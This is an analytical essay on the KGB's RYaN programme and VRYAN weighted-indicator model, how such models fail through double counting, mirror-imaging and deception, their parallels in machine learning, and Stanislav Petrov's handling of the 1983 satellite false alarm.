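The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists the signs the KGB was looking for in five areas: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. It divides each area into general tasks and then into observable details. The first political task is to discover a decision to attack. One sign of such a decision is an extraordinary meeting of the US National Security Council (1.1), and the signs of that meeting include the arrival of former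 presidents in Washington (1.1.3) and a large number of official cars in the White House car park (1.1.6).

Many of the military indicators are what any warning analyst would look for, such as missile submarines leaving port in a hurry or crews loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft that are not normally on alert. Others seem very weak, like officials all leaving a dinner or a ball unexpectedly. The catalogue also includes a large increase in anti-Soviet propaganda and press statements that Soviet policy was becoming more aggressive. Western anger after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983 would have fitted both.

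The commentators in Schaefer and colleagues disagree about how sensible the scheme was. Nate Jones thinks the full catalogue makes RYaN look more rational than the shorter list that Gordievsky published. Fischer considers the scheme out of date because it suited an age when countries took a long time to mobilise. Some indicators, such as the stockpiling of oil and the mass slaughter of cattle, were based on the assumption that NATO would prepare for war as the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would have done. Fischer suspects that the KGB, which had little experience of this kind of warning, was reusing the lessons of the German invasion of 1941. If so, the catalogue and the computer model were based on much the same case.

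The KGB was aware of some of these problems. In August 1984 Major General Shapkin, a deputy head of its foreign intelligence directorate, discussed RYaN with the East Germans in Berlin. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, recorded the talks in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984). Shapkin pointed out that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily set off all the measures in the catalogue. He wanted to limit the list to measures indispensable for an attack, and warned against being deceived by the sheer number of indicators. The KGB preferred to obtain documents that revealed the decision itself, and meant the indicators for cases where it couldn't.

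The catalogue eventually had 292 indicators. In 1986 Wolf's service reported that it had "covered" 226 of them, or 77 per cent, to varying degrees. Fischer finds the meaning of "covered" unclear. It probably meant that the service had some way of watching for those indicators, since the East Germans would be unlikely to have used a progress report to disclose that 226 signs of a nuclear attack had appeared.

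### Reports that the officers did not believe

Gordievsky described RYaN as "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they were sceptical of it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more.

According to PFIAB, none of the political officers who worked on RYaN in London believed that an attack was near, and two of them complained to the head of the residency that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the residency was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

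In March 1984 the head of the residency told an officer to report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The story came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format the residency had not used for more than three years. KGB field reports did not usually name their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow might not have realised that this one came from the press. Moscow had also asked for evidence of blood drives, and the residency reported a local campaign for blood donors. Headquarters praised this report as especially interesting.

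A report of a blood drive has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because blood drives are common and an officer who has to report every one he hears about will send much the same report whether or not an attack is coming. As these reports accumulated, they were mostly evidence that Moscow had asked for them.

The demand for a report every two weeks could have worked against this. If officers had regularly reported finding nothing, that would have been evidence that no attack was coming. But the London residency often missed the deadline, and when it did report, it sent whatever "evidence" it could find.

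It is hard to tell how much the circle added to the fear in Moscow. Much of the detail about London probably comes from Gordievsky, who Colom Piella thinks may have misread or exaggerated at least one telegram. The reporting continued after the fear had faded. In January 1985 the acting head of the London residency tried to discuss RYaN with a senior friend in Moscow, who answered with what PFIAB calls "a strong Russian expletive". When NATO practised nuclear consultations in 1987, the RYaN report correctly described them as part of an exercise. So collecting indicators didn't always produce alarm, and the circle probably amplified a fear Soviet leaders already had.

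### How good the evidence is

Surviving documents from several countries leave little doubt that RYaN existed. Some of them also support what PFIAB had learned from secret sources. The board reported in 1990 that the KGB had assembled 50 officers in a new section to process RYaN information. According to Wolf's note, which became public much later, the KGB set aside 300 posts for RYaN, 50 of them for a new division that it created in July 1984. This match is a reason to take PFIAB's secret sources seriously, but someone who knew how many people worked on RYaN did not necessarily know what the computer model calculated.

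The evidence for the model is weaker. American intelligence received its most important information about the model in the spring of 1987, and CIA analysts then judged its existence "likely". The 1988 estimate described the information as incomplete but reliable. Fischer's account of the 1981 forecast supports the idea that the KGB had such a program, though he may have relied on some of the same sources. The model probably existed, but the reports of the 40,000 elements, the 200 employees and the scores all come from people whose names and access to the model remain secret.

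The East German files don't confirm any of these figures. Fischer, in his commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, found no sign that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights, and he could not tell whether any particular number of them would have counted as a warning of an attack. According to Colom Piella, the KGB had filled seven binders with indicators by October 1983 but had not decided how to select or weight them, or who would lead the project.

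If VRYAN and RYaN were a single system, this would be difficult to reconcile with a model that had been using 40,000 weighted elements since 1979. Colom Piella suggests that they were separate and that the model belonged to the Ministry of Defence. He thinks Gordievsky confused the model with RYaN's computer system, and that American intelligence repeated the mistake. Part of his evidence is a record of a May 1990 interview, which describes a large computer model in the ministry that gave numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors. Schaefer and colleagues attribute the description to Gordievsky, but Colom Piella's reference gives only an unnamed official.

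Colom Piella is probably right that the systems were separate, but the case for placing the model in the Ministry of Defence is weaker. PFIAB describes a KGB model with KGB staff, and seems to have learned about it from sources other than Gordievsky. Colom Piella also argues that RYaN began years after the model entered service, although he traces both projects to 1979. He acknowledges that the German files cannot confirm his theory. Wolf's note does not mention a model that scored the balance of power, but the KGB might not have told the East Germans about it.

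Colom Piella's main conclusion is that RYaN was still only a project in November 1983, and so could not have warned of an attack during NATO's Able Archer exercise that month. This depends on what counts as operational. The central system for processing indicators was clearly unfinished, since in August 1984 Shapkin was still describing plans for technology to transmit and evaluate the reports in real time. He also warned the East Germans that, in Soviet experience, computer projects were not always implemented. But the London residency had been under orders to report every two weeks since February 1983, and Colom Piella accepts that these orders were authentic. He suggests that Moscow may have wanted the reports to test its indicators. Even so, someone in Moscow could have read an alarming cable and believed it without a computer.

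Wolf and Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, both later dismissed RYaN, though neither was criticising the model that scored Soviet power. Wolf called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs. Bakatin called it "an atavism of the Cold War" and said it amounted to regular reports that no country planned to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Bakatin's remark fits the later years best, and Wolf had reasons to play down his own part. In February 1985 Mielke made early warning of a nuclear attack an absolute priority for the Stasi, and Wolf's service built its own version of RYaN, which he left out of his memoirs.

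Nobody has established whether the reports from abroad ever went into that model. PFIAB writes that even innocuous information ended up in "the data base", but it is unclear which database it means. It is also unknown whether the scores changed any decision. According to the American estimate of 1988, they may have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters, but the timing gives this only limited support. The only dated score, 45, was close to the critical threshold, but it is from 1984, and by the middle of that year the urgency at headquarters was already fading.

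## How weighted-indicator models fail against a new adversary

Someone who sees only a score, such as VRYAN's 45, cannot tell which of the assumptions behind it are false. VRYAN's formula remains secret, but weighted-indicator models all have much the same form, and that is enough to work out how they fail when the adversary differs from the one their builders had in mind.

### The formula and what it assumes

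The model multiplies the value of each indicator by its weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The model multiplies each indicator's value x by a weight w and adds the results to get a total S. The value might be 1 if someone has observed the event and 0 if not, or it might be a quantity such as a number of warheads. The model gives a warning if S reaches a threshold T, although in VRYAN's case a low result was the warning.

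Anyone who relies on the result assumes that the observers have reported correctly and that each indicator matters as much for this adversary as for the one the weights came from. They also assume that each indicator is separate evidence, worth the same whatever else is happening. Finally, they assume that whoever chose the threshold made a sensible guess about how likely an attack was before considering the indicators, and about how bad a false alarm and a missed attack would be.

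If all this holds, adding the weights is correct. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a model whose weights are the logarithms of those ratios gives the same answer as Bayes' rule.

Suppose the starting odds of an attack are one to 100,000 and observers report five indicators. In the reference case, each indicator was nine times as likely before an attack as at other times. Multiplying the starting odds by nine five times gives odds of 0.59 to one, or a 37 per cent chance of attack. In base-10 logarithms, the same calculation starts at −5 and adds about 0.95 for each indicator, for a total of about −0.23. The 37 per cent could be thousands of times too high even though the arithmetic is correct.

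### Weights from an old war

VRYAN's weights reportedly came from the Second World War, and *A Cold War Conundrum* finds that memories of Hitler's attack in June 1941 also influenced RYaN.

A single attack provides very little evidence about how much weight an indicator should have. Suppose an indicator preceded the only known attack, and that it also appears 10 per cent of the time when no attack is coming. Even if it preceded only 5 per cent of all attacks, it would have a one in twenty chance of appearing before the first. The record is therefore compatible with the indicator preceding anywhere from about 5 to 100 per cent of attacks. Its likelihood ratio could be as high as 10, or as low as 0.5, which would make it evidence against an attack.

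Weights that were right for the old adversary can also be wrong for the new one. If each of the five indicators in the example is three times as likely before an attack by the new adversary, instead of nine times, the chance of attack is 0.24 per cent instead of 37 per cent. The difference is so large because the threefold error is multiplied across all five indicators.

Germany had to move roughly three million soldiers to the Soviet border before invading in 1941, which took months. A large troop movement was therefore an almost necessary sign of a German invasion, but the United States could have launched a missile attack without one because its missiles were already in their silos.

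Even the same state may prepare differently the next time. Grabo's *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, a classified textbook from 1972, gives an example. Soviet preparations to suppress the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took only a few days. But some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, then waited there for more than three months. A defector said his regiment received its basic load of ammunition on 9 May, but the army then took it back. An analyst who had based the indicators' weights on Hungary would have expected an invasion in May, and by August might have stopped believing the indicators.

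American analysts learned some of this from experience and made sensible corrections to their indicator lists, but each correction came only after a crisis. Their early lists covered the whole "Sino-Soviet Bloc", but they later wrote separate lists for the Soviet Union and China. They also stopped sorting most indicators into long-range and short-range, because guesses about timing had proved misleading. After 1968 they revised the Soviet lists again.

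### Power in place of intent

VRYAN's score could fall without a hostile act by anyone, just because American power grew faster than Soviet power. If American power grows by 5 per cent a year while Soviet power stands still, a Soviet score of 45 becomes 42.9 after one year, 40.8 after two and 38.9 after three, so it falls below the critical threshold of 40 during the third year. If Soviet power also grows, by 2 per cent a year, the score still falls below 40 in the fifth year.

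Economic growth of this kind is about equally likely whether or not a country is planning an attack, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Such growth is a warning only if one assumes, as the KGB did, that a much stronger United States might strike.

The Second World War and the early Cold War are both poor support for that premise. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although the American economy was several times larger. A model like VRYAN would have scored the United States far above 100 relative to Japan on the day of Pearl Harbor. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union, though the large Soviet army in Europe may have been part of the reason. The factors that decide who wins a long war are probably poor predictors of which country will start it.

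Still, ignoring capability would be a mistake. In November 1950 the allied forces in Korea kept advancing because their commanders presumed that China did not intend to intervene, and they made no preparations in case it did. Grabo also gives the example of the enormous allied build-up in Britain in the spring of 1944. She thinks it would have been ridiculous for the German High Command to doubt that an invasion was coming.

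The build-up in Britain was strong evidence because it was expensive and had few uses other than an invasion. A larger economy or a better computer industry has many other uses. A model can include both kinds of capability, but a single score for national power mixes them.

### Exercises and double counting

Many indicators have innocent causes. Military exercises are the most troublesome of these because they practise what forces would do in a war. The KGB catalogue of 1984 includes mass flights of troops to Europe in C-5A and C-141 transport aircraft, the distribution of protective gear and the start of NATO's nuclear consultations. Nate Jones, in his commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, shows how closely NATO's exercises in the autumn of 1983 matched such items. The United States flew 16,000 troops to Europe on flights that kept radio silence. During Able Archer, participants put on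 protective gear and moved to an alternate headquarters. PFIAB heard that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

The KGB knew about the problem but dealt with it inconsistently. One item in the catalogue covers unusual activity in NATO staffs only if it is not part of a large exercise. Another covers units that stay at increased readiness "under the pretext" of an exercise. It was reasonable to suspect that an exercise might be a pretext, because the Soviet Union had moved troops into Czechoslovakia under the name of an exercise in June 1968, two months before the invasion. So it would be wrong to give every exercise a weight of zero. The useful evidence is how this year's exercise differs from last year's, which a yes-or-no indicator cannot record.

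An exercise also sets off many indicators at once, as does a political crisis. If the US National Security Council met late one evening, observers might report eight items from the catalogue:

- frequent visits to the White House by leading politicians
- most of the council's members in Washington at the same time
- many official cars in the White House car park
- cancelled trips and speeches
- officials turning down receptions
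- officials leaving dinners early
- government offices working late
- cabinet secretaries arriving at their departments at odd hours

These are eight observations of one event. Once an analyst knows about the meeting, the cars outside provide almost no new evidence, because they would be there whatever the meeting was about. But the weighted sum still counts each item at full weight.

Double counting was also a weakness of an early American attempt to put numbers on indicators. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner describe an experiment from the early 1960s for the National Indications Center, the American office responsible for strategic warning. They acknowledge that the judges weighted each indicator separately, although analysts in practice consider many of them in pairs or clusters. They recommend defining such groups and treating each as a unit.

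If all five indicators from the earlier example come from one exercise, they count only once. The odds of attack then rise ninefold, from one to 100,000 to nine to 100,000, which is a chance of about 0.009 per cent. Even this assumes that a country about to attack is nine times as likely to hold such an exercise as one that is not. If the exercise takes place every year whether or not an attack is planned, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the five indicators do not change the odds.

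| What is true of the five indicators | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| Independent, each nine times likelier before an attack | 37% |
| Independent, each three times likelier for the new adversary | 0.24% |
| All from one exercise, itself nine times likelier before an attack | 0.009% |
| All from an exercise that takes place every year regardless | 0.001% |

A model with weights from the reference case gives the same score in all four rows, because observers have reported the same five indicators in each. Someone who knows NATO's exercise calendar can tell the rows apart in a minute, but only if they can see the indicators themselves and not just the total.

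### An enemy who prepares as we would

When analysts have no record of how an adversary prepares for war, they tend to assume it would prepare as their own side would. Intelligence analysts call this mirror-imaging. The KGB's watch for a mass slaughter of cattle was one example. Its suspicion of exercises may have been another, since the Soviet Union had used exercises to prepare for its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. The KGB may also have been mirror-imaging when it assumed that superiority would tempt the United States to strike, which fits the Soviet military's own belief in striking first.

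Mirror-imaging enters the model when someone chooses the indicators, so better data won't remove it. If the adversary would never slaughter its cattle before a war, even perfect reporting on cattle won't help predict one. The model also leaves out the signs that nobody thought of, and its output doesn't show that they are missing.

People also make this mistake without a model. In 1984, American intelligence estimates stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. PFIAB thought the evidence did not justify such certainty. It warned against assuming that because Americans knew they would not start a war, Soviet leaders knew it too. This is a problem for using people to screen a model's output, because a reviewer from the same service as the model's builders probably shares their picture of the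 enemy.

### Hidden and faked indicators

An adversary who knows which indicators the other side is watching can hide the real signs of an attack or produce false ones. Hiding makes an indicator less likely to appear before an attack, and faking makes it more likely to appear when there is none. Both bring the indicator's likelihood ratio closer to 1, but its weight in the model stays the same.

Suppose an indicator appears before 90 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. Its likelihood ratio is nine, and its absence cuts the odds of an attack to a ninth. If the attacker can hide it four times out of five, it appears before only 18 per cent of attacks. Its likelihood ratio falls to 1.8, and its absence cuts the odds by less than a tenth. Concealment therefore makes the indicator nearly useless for both warning and reassurance.

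The five judges in Ramsey and Boerner's experiment seem to have allowed for this. They weighted a major move of long-range bombers to forward bases as evidence against a pre-emptive attack, even though such a move would fit one well. Ramsey and Boerner's explanation was that the move is easy to detect, so a country planning a surprise would avoid it. They also suggested grouping indicators by how easily the other side could manipulate them.

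Someone can also create false indicators without meaning to. PFIAB quotes the FBI on double agents, whom the Soviets took for their own spies but American agencies controlled. In some of these operations, the agencies had handed over material that could be read as a sign of American plans for a pre-emptive attack, presumably to make the agents credible. There is no evidence that this material reached VRYAN, but a clerk entering data would have had no reason to leave it out.

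Grabo suspected that a computer would be easier to deceive than an alert analyst. A good deception makes a false account look more probable than the truth, so a program that adds up evidence will tend to rate that account higher. An analyst who sees through the deception must be relying on something other than the quantity of evidence. This is plausible, but deception works on people too. In 1944 the German High Command knew that an invasion was coming, yet the Allies persuaded it that the main landing would be near Calais.

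### When reactions become indicators

A government that believes an unfavorable score will take precautions, and the other side may notice them and respond. Some of those responses are on the first government's list of indicators. For example, the KGB's catalogue listed Western press statements about Soviet aggressiveness, which the Soviet Union could provoke just by preparing for the attack it feared.

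The size of the effect depends on how strongly the two sides react. Suppose each point added to a danger score leads to precautions and responses that add another k points. An initial rise of four points then grows to 4 ÷ (1 − k). If k is 0.5, the final rise is eight points, and if k is 0.9, it is 40. If k is 1 or more, the score keeps rising until one side stops reacting. An analyst who treats each rise as new evidence about the enemy is partly measuring his own government's behaviour.

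Parts of such a loop did exist in the early 1980s. In May 1981 the Soviet Navy cut the time allowed for missile submarines under repair to be ready to launch from eight days to 48 hours. "Intensive maintenance activity at submarine bases" was one of the American indicators in the experiment of the early 1960s. If American forces had responded by rushing their own submarines to sea, that would have matched an indicator in the KGB's catalogue. But American analysts mostly didn't believe that the Soviet fear was real, and PFIAB does not describe any such escalation. Their mistake about Soviet beliefs may have prevented a full loop, but that was luck and can't be relied on.

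### Grabo's distrust of computed warning

Grabo spent a chapter of the *Handbook* on whether computers could help with strategic warning. Her objections to letting a computer make the warning judgement also apply to numerical weights for individual indicators, though she did not discuss them. Computers are good at mathematical problems and at problems that repeat often enough to show what is normal. Warning crises are rare, differ from one another, and depend on what a few people decide. The data are always incomplete, and analysts often cannot establish whether the most important reports are true.

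She also thought the choice of what to enter would decide the result. An analyst can select indications to support completely different conclusions, and a computer's conclusions would differ with the selections it was given. The person entering the data, who would not normally be senior, might then have more influence on the decision than the policy-maker. In a crisis the staff can barely keep up with reading the reports, so the newest and most important information may never get into the machine.

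Grabo's remarks on indicator lists are a further reason to doubt any threshold. Even a great national mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a long list, and intelligence services will observe a still smaller fraction. So no particular share of the list means an attack is coming. Grabo wrote that the "mere ticking off of items" had never produced warning and never would. She thought the greatest benefit of a list might be what analysts learned while writing it.

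Grabo preferred to keep a chronology. The analyst records every unusual event or rumour under the date it happened, which may be long before anyone reported it. When several preparations began in the same week, the analyst can see that one decision may explain them all. Grabo also wanted the chronology to include actions by the analyst's own side that might explain what the enemy was doing. This helps with double counting and the reaction loop, since it makes a common cause or a provocation visible. But a chronology takes a lot of work, and she admits that analysts rarely have time for it in a sudden crisis, when they need it most.

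She did want computers to store facts. When the Cuban missile crisis broke out in 1962, reports said some Soviet units were at "combat readiness number one". The people responsible for American warning judgements could not find out in time whether this was the highest level of readiness or the lowest, although the answer was in Soviet documents the United States already had.

Grabo's argument is strongest on the uniqueness of crises and the poor quality of the data. Her point about selection applies equally to an analyst writing prose, who also decides what to leave out. She also does not test whether experienced analysts do better than a formula, though psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence on this question.

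### What explicit weights are good for

The best argument for a weighted model is that other people can see the weights and object to them. Ramsey and Boerner pointed out that analysts already compare events with a pattern in their heads. Nobody else can examine that pattern, and it may change from week to week without the analyst noticing.

Their experiment shows that writing judgements down can help resolve disagreements. They took 28 of the center's 123 indicators and seven explanations for Soviet behaviour, including a surprise attack, a limited war and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Five people with experience of warning gave each indicator a weight from −2 to +2 for each explanation, making 196 judgements per person. They agreed closely on many indicators and had to write down their reasons where they disagreed. Some differences were fundamental, but others arose because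 the judges understood terms such as "limited war" differently. Much of the disagreement disappeared once they agreed on definitions.

The American list included more belligerent Soviet propaganda and a sudden shift to softer propaganda. Both would raise a single danger score, so almost any change in tone would count as a sign of war. Using several explanations also solved this problem, because softer propaganda can count towards a surprise attack while belligerence counts towards something else.

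Ramsey and Boerner then used a computer to find the combinations of eight indicators that best separated the seven explanations. One combination, which mainly separated general war from limited war, gave expanded submarine operations a weight of −0.86, consultation among communist leaders +0.56, and the forward move of bombers only +0.13. A sceptical colleague could see these weights and ask why the bombers mattered so little.

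They concluded that the experiment seemed to have established the validity of the approach, but it showed only that five colleagues had fairly consistent beliefs and that the statistics reproduced those beliefs. It involved no real attack, so the judges could all have been wrong.

PFIAB also favoured explicit weights. It wanted analysts to give each plausible explanation for Soviet behaviour two weights, the probability that it was correct and the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst might reasonably have thought a real Soviet fear of attack less likely than propaganda, but would have had to record that ignoring a real fear was much more dangerous than ignoring propaganda. A single score for the chance of war cannot record both judgements.

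Explicit weights make some failures easier to repair than others. Analysts can group indicators that share a cause, compare each exercise with previous years and change a weight that no longer fits. But adjusting the weights cannot repair a score of national power, because the score never included information about intent. Explicit weights also help only if inspecting them is practicable. It is hard to see how anyone could have checked all of VRYAN's 40,000 weighted elements. At ten minutes each, the job would have taken more than 6,600 hours, or over three years of full-time work.

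### The same fault in machine learning

In machine learning, a program works out the weights from past examples instead of taking them from experts. Logistic regression, one of the most common methods, computes the same weighted sum, then converts it into a probability. A neural network combines many weighted sums in layers. The training data take the place of the reference case, and the program can fail in a similar way when new cases differ from them, a difference researchers call distribution shift.

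Sometimes only the base rate differs. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so that it has enough of the rare kind to learn from. Suppose a classifier trained this way to recognise preparations for an attack gives a new case a 90 per cent chance of being real. With equal numbers in training, 90 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of nine. If the actual odds before the evidence were one to 100,000, the chance of an attack is about 0.009 per cent, as with the single exercise above. The classifier's likelihood ratio is correct but its starting odds are wrong, and its developers can correct them if they know the real base rate.

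The inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. A program that sorts missiles into five known types usually has to assign them probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. It then labels a missile of a sixth type as whichever known type it most resembles, sometimes with high confidence. Software that filters out false missile tracks, of the sort Agahi described in 2026, could discard an unfamiliar weapon because it resembles the errors the software was trained to remove.

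The hardest case is when the inputs look familiar but their meaning has changed. Troop flights that accompanied an exercise in every past year might this year be the start of an attack. Programs that forecast civil wars have a similar weakness. They rely heavily on recent violence in the same place, so they are much better at predicting that a war will continue than that one will start in a peaceful country.

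Ordinary testing can miss these problems. Developers usually hold back part of their data and check the program against it, but the held-back cases come from the same period and adversaries as the rest, so a program can do very well on them and still fail against a new enemy. Retraining requires examples of how the new enemy behaves, and for nuclear attack there are none. Developers can simulate attacks instead, but the program will then reflect its designers' beliefs about the enemy, much as the KGB's catalogue reflected the beliefs of the officers who wrote it.

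A large neural network is also harder to inspect than VRYAN, because it may have billions of weights, few of which correspond to anything a reviewer could name. Developers can add a second program that flags inputs unlike the training data and passes them to a person. This should help with a new type of missile, but it would probably not flag an exercise that looked the same as last year's and was cover for an attack.

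## What gut judgement was in 1983

The argument for a human check assumes that people can catch errors a program misses. The usual evidence is two decisions from the autumn of 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, dismissed a computer's report of an American missile attack. Six weeks later Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, advised against responding to an unusual Soviet alert. Only Petrov had to judge a conclusion that a computer had reached. Neither man ignored his warning, although the news site The Conversation describes both as having done so and says they may have prevented a nuclear war.

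### The night of 26 September

Petrov was a lieutenant colonel and software engineer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of "combat algorithms" for Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He mostly worked on the software but regularly took shifts in the command bunker, Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow. That night he was standing in for a sick colleague.

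Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". The system reported one missile from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the siren sounded again a minute later for a second missile. The system then reported a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

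Petrov's job was to tell his superiors, who probably already knew about the alarm, whether the attack was real. Russia Matters writes that the system sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, but *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this only as possible. Petrov asked the operators who watched the American missile fields by other means, and they had seen nothing. But they were a support service, and his instructions were to go by the computer. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he decided that the alarm was false less than five minutes after it began. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

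Stanislav Petrov told others about the alarm, although the BBC's article begins by saying he kept it to himself. He wasn't sure the alarm was false. He later put the odds at 50-50, and he knew he had been right only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had exploded.

Petrov's commander praised him at first. Investigators then pressed him on why he had not written everything down, and he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He thought nobody could reward him without blaming the eminent scientists who had designed the system. The case stayed secret until the early 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, the former commander of the Soviet missile defence forces, disclosed it.

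### Sunlight on high clouds

The best explanation of the alarm is a reconstruction that Forden and colleagues present as a guess. Oko's satellites followed elongated orbits that took them about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there they saw the American missile fields at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. Sunlight reflected from the ground would pass through a lot of air, which absorbs most of it at the infrared wavelengths the satellites probably used.

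On 26 September the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, and a straight line from it through Malmstrom would have continued to the sun. Any high clouds over the base would have been above much of the air that absorbs sunlight. Near the equinox they could also have reflected sunlight like mirrors instead of scattering it in all directions. Different clouds would have caught the sun one after another, and the computer would have counted each reflection as a launch.

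The designers had chosen this viewing angle to keep out reflected sunlight, but on this occasion it made the reflection much stronger. The four later "missiles" had the same cause as the first, so they added almost no evidence of an attack, but the system raised the alert to "missile strike" in response. The same double counting affects weighted-indicator models.

Chatham House writes that Petrov checked readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched. This is hard to reconcile with the sunlight explanation, since the reflection depended on one satellite's position. The Soviet Union seems to have accepted something like that explanation, because the following year it apparently began using a satellite in a different kind of orbit to watch the same missile fields from a second angle.

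### If Petrov had confirmed the attack

In the popular version, a nuclear war would have started if Petrov had reported the warning as real. The BBC calls retaliation "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the sunlight reconstruction, disagrees. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

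Podvig's reason is that Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch. The alarm had to pass through the air defence forces and the General Staff before it reached the political leadership. If they had all believed it, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. By his account, the order itself would have come only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

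Others doubt that the Soviet Union would have waited that long. Blair (2014) wrote that it had followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. In a report that the National Security Archive published in 2025, the CIA also attributed that doctrine to the Soviet Union, drawing on secret Warsaw Pact writings.

This disagreement does not matter much for Petrov's case, because even a government prepared to launch on warning has to believe the warning. This one came from a single new system and reported five missiles, and radars could have confirmed or refuted it about ten minutes after Petrov's call. Podvig is therefore probably right about that night, even if he is wrong about the doctrine. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the most likely harm would have been the preliminary command, which would have removed one safeguard during a very tense month.

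The doctrine would have mattered more if the false alarm had been larger. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent missiles.

### Petrov's reasons

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) summarises the three main reasons Petrov gave in later interviews for judging the alarm false: a real American attack would have been massive, the satellite system was unreliable, and the ground radars showed nothing.

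The radar reason has a timing problem. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet radars gave about 15 minutes' warning and satellites about 30. A missile launched when the siren sounded would therefore have come into the radars' view roughly 15 minutes later, but Petrov decided within five. The radars would have shown nothing by then even if an attack was under way, so the lack of a radar detection had a likelihood ratio of 1 when he decided and became strong evidence only later.

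Petrov may have remembered a later reassurance as one of his reasons, or the people who retold the story may have confused the radars with the other operators, who had also seen nothing. Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented a visual check. If so, the operators might have seen nothing even during a real launch.

Petrov's doubts about the satellites were better founded. He knew that the system had been rushed into service, and he had been debugging its main computer for several weeks. He was also suspicious because the detection had passed all 28 or 29 checks, and he wasn't sure that a real one could have done so under those conditions. So the "highest" rating, which should have convinced him that the attack was real, made him suspect a fault. The rating measured how well the signal matched the program's criteria for a launch and could not account for the chance that those criteria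 were wrong.

Petrov seems to have relied most on the number of missiles. He had often heard in briefings that an American strike would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. How much a report of five missiles lowers the chance of an attack depends on how often real attacks would start that small. Suppose that 90 per cent of false alarms show a handful of missiles, and that everything else Petrov knew made an attack and a false alarm equally likely. The report then lowers the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent if 5 per cent of American attacks would start small, but only to about 36 per cent if half of them would.

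The number therefore counted against an attack only because of what Petrov believed about the enemy, much as VRYAN's score indicated danger only because of what the KGB believed. His belief was reasonable in peacetime, because a surprise attack would have to destroy the Soviet missiles before they could be fired, and five warheads could not do that. But American policy since 1980 had also provided for selective strikes, and in the script for Able Archer that November, NATO used nuclear weapons in a limited way after losing ground in a conventional war. If a real nuclear attack had begun that way, Petrov's reasoning would have led him to dismiss it as a false alarm.

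The same reasoning would have failed in the American false alarm of November 1979. The displays showed a massive attack, so an officer who judged by the number of missiles would have believed the alarm was real.

### What a program could have known

Soviet engineers could easily have programmed a rule based on the number of missiles detected, which Chatham House lists among the factors a warning algorithm could consider. Such a rule would have marked the alarm of 26 September as doubtful, but also a small real attack. It would have applied no matter who was on duty.

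Comparing satellite data with radar data is even easier to automate, and a program would have got the timing right. It could have calculated when each radar should detect the first warhead and given no weight to the lack of detections before then.

Doubt about the system itself is harder to program. A program can lower its confidence when it has a record of false alarms, but Oko had been in service for less than a year. A careful designer could have capped the reliability rating until the system had proved reliable, or added a warning for signals that passed the checks too easily, but only by thinking of the problem beforehand. The men who designed Oko were proud that computers made the assessment, so they were unlikely to build in distrust of it.

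Petrov's reasons could all have been written into a program, but nobody had done it. He brought them together in a few minutes, without a list, when his instructions were to accept the computer's answer. This ability is useful for checking machine assessments, because the errors that remain are the ones the designers did not foresee. Once someone has stated a reason, engineers can add it to the program, and the next officer will need to find a new one.

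### Perroots and the Soviet alert

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. According to a British intelligence report published by the National Security Archive, the 1983 exercise used new procedures and message formats, and simulated a move from normal readiness through the stages of alert. Perroots (1989), in *End of Tour Report Addendum*, recalled no more tension in Europe than normal. The only oddity beforehand was that Soviet listening units had not gone home after NATO's earlier autumn exercises.

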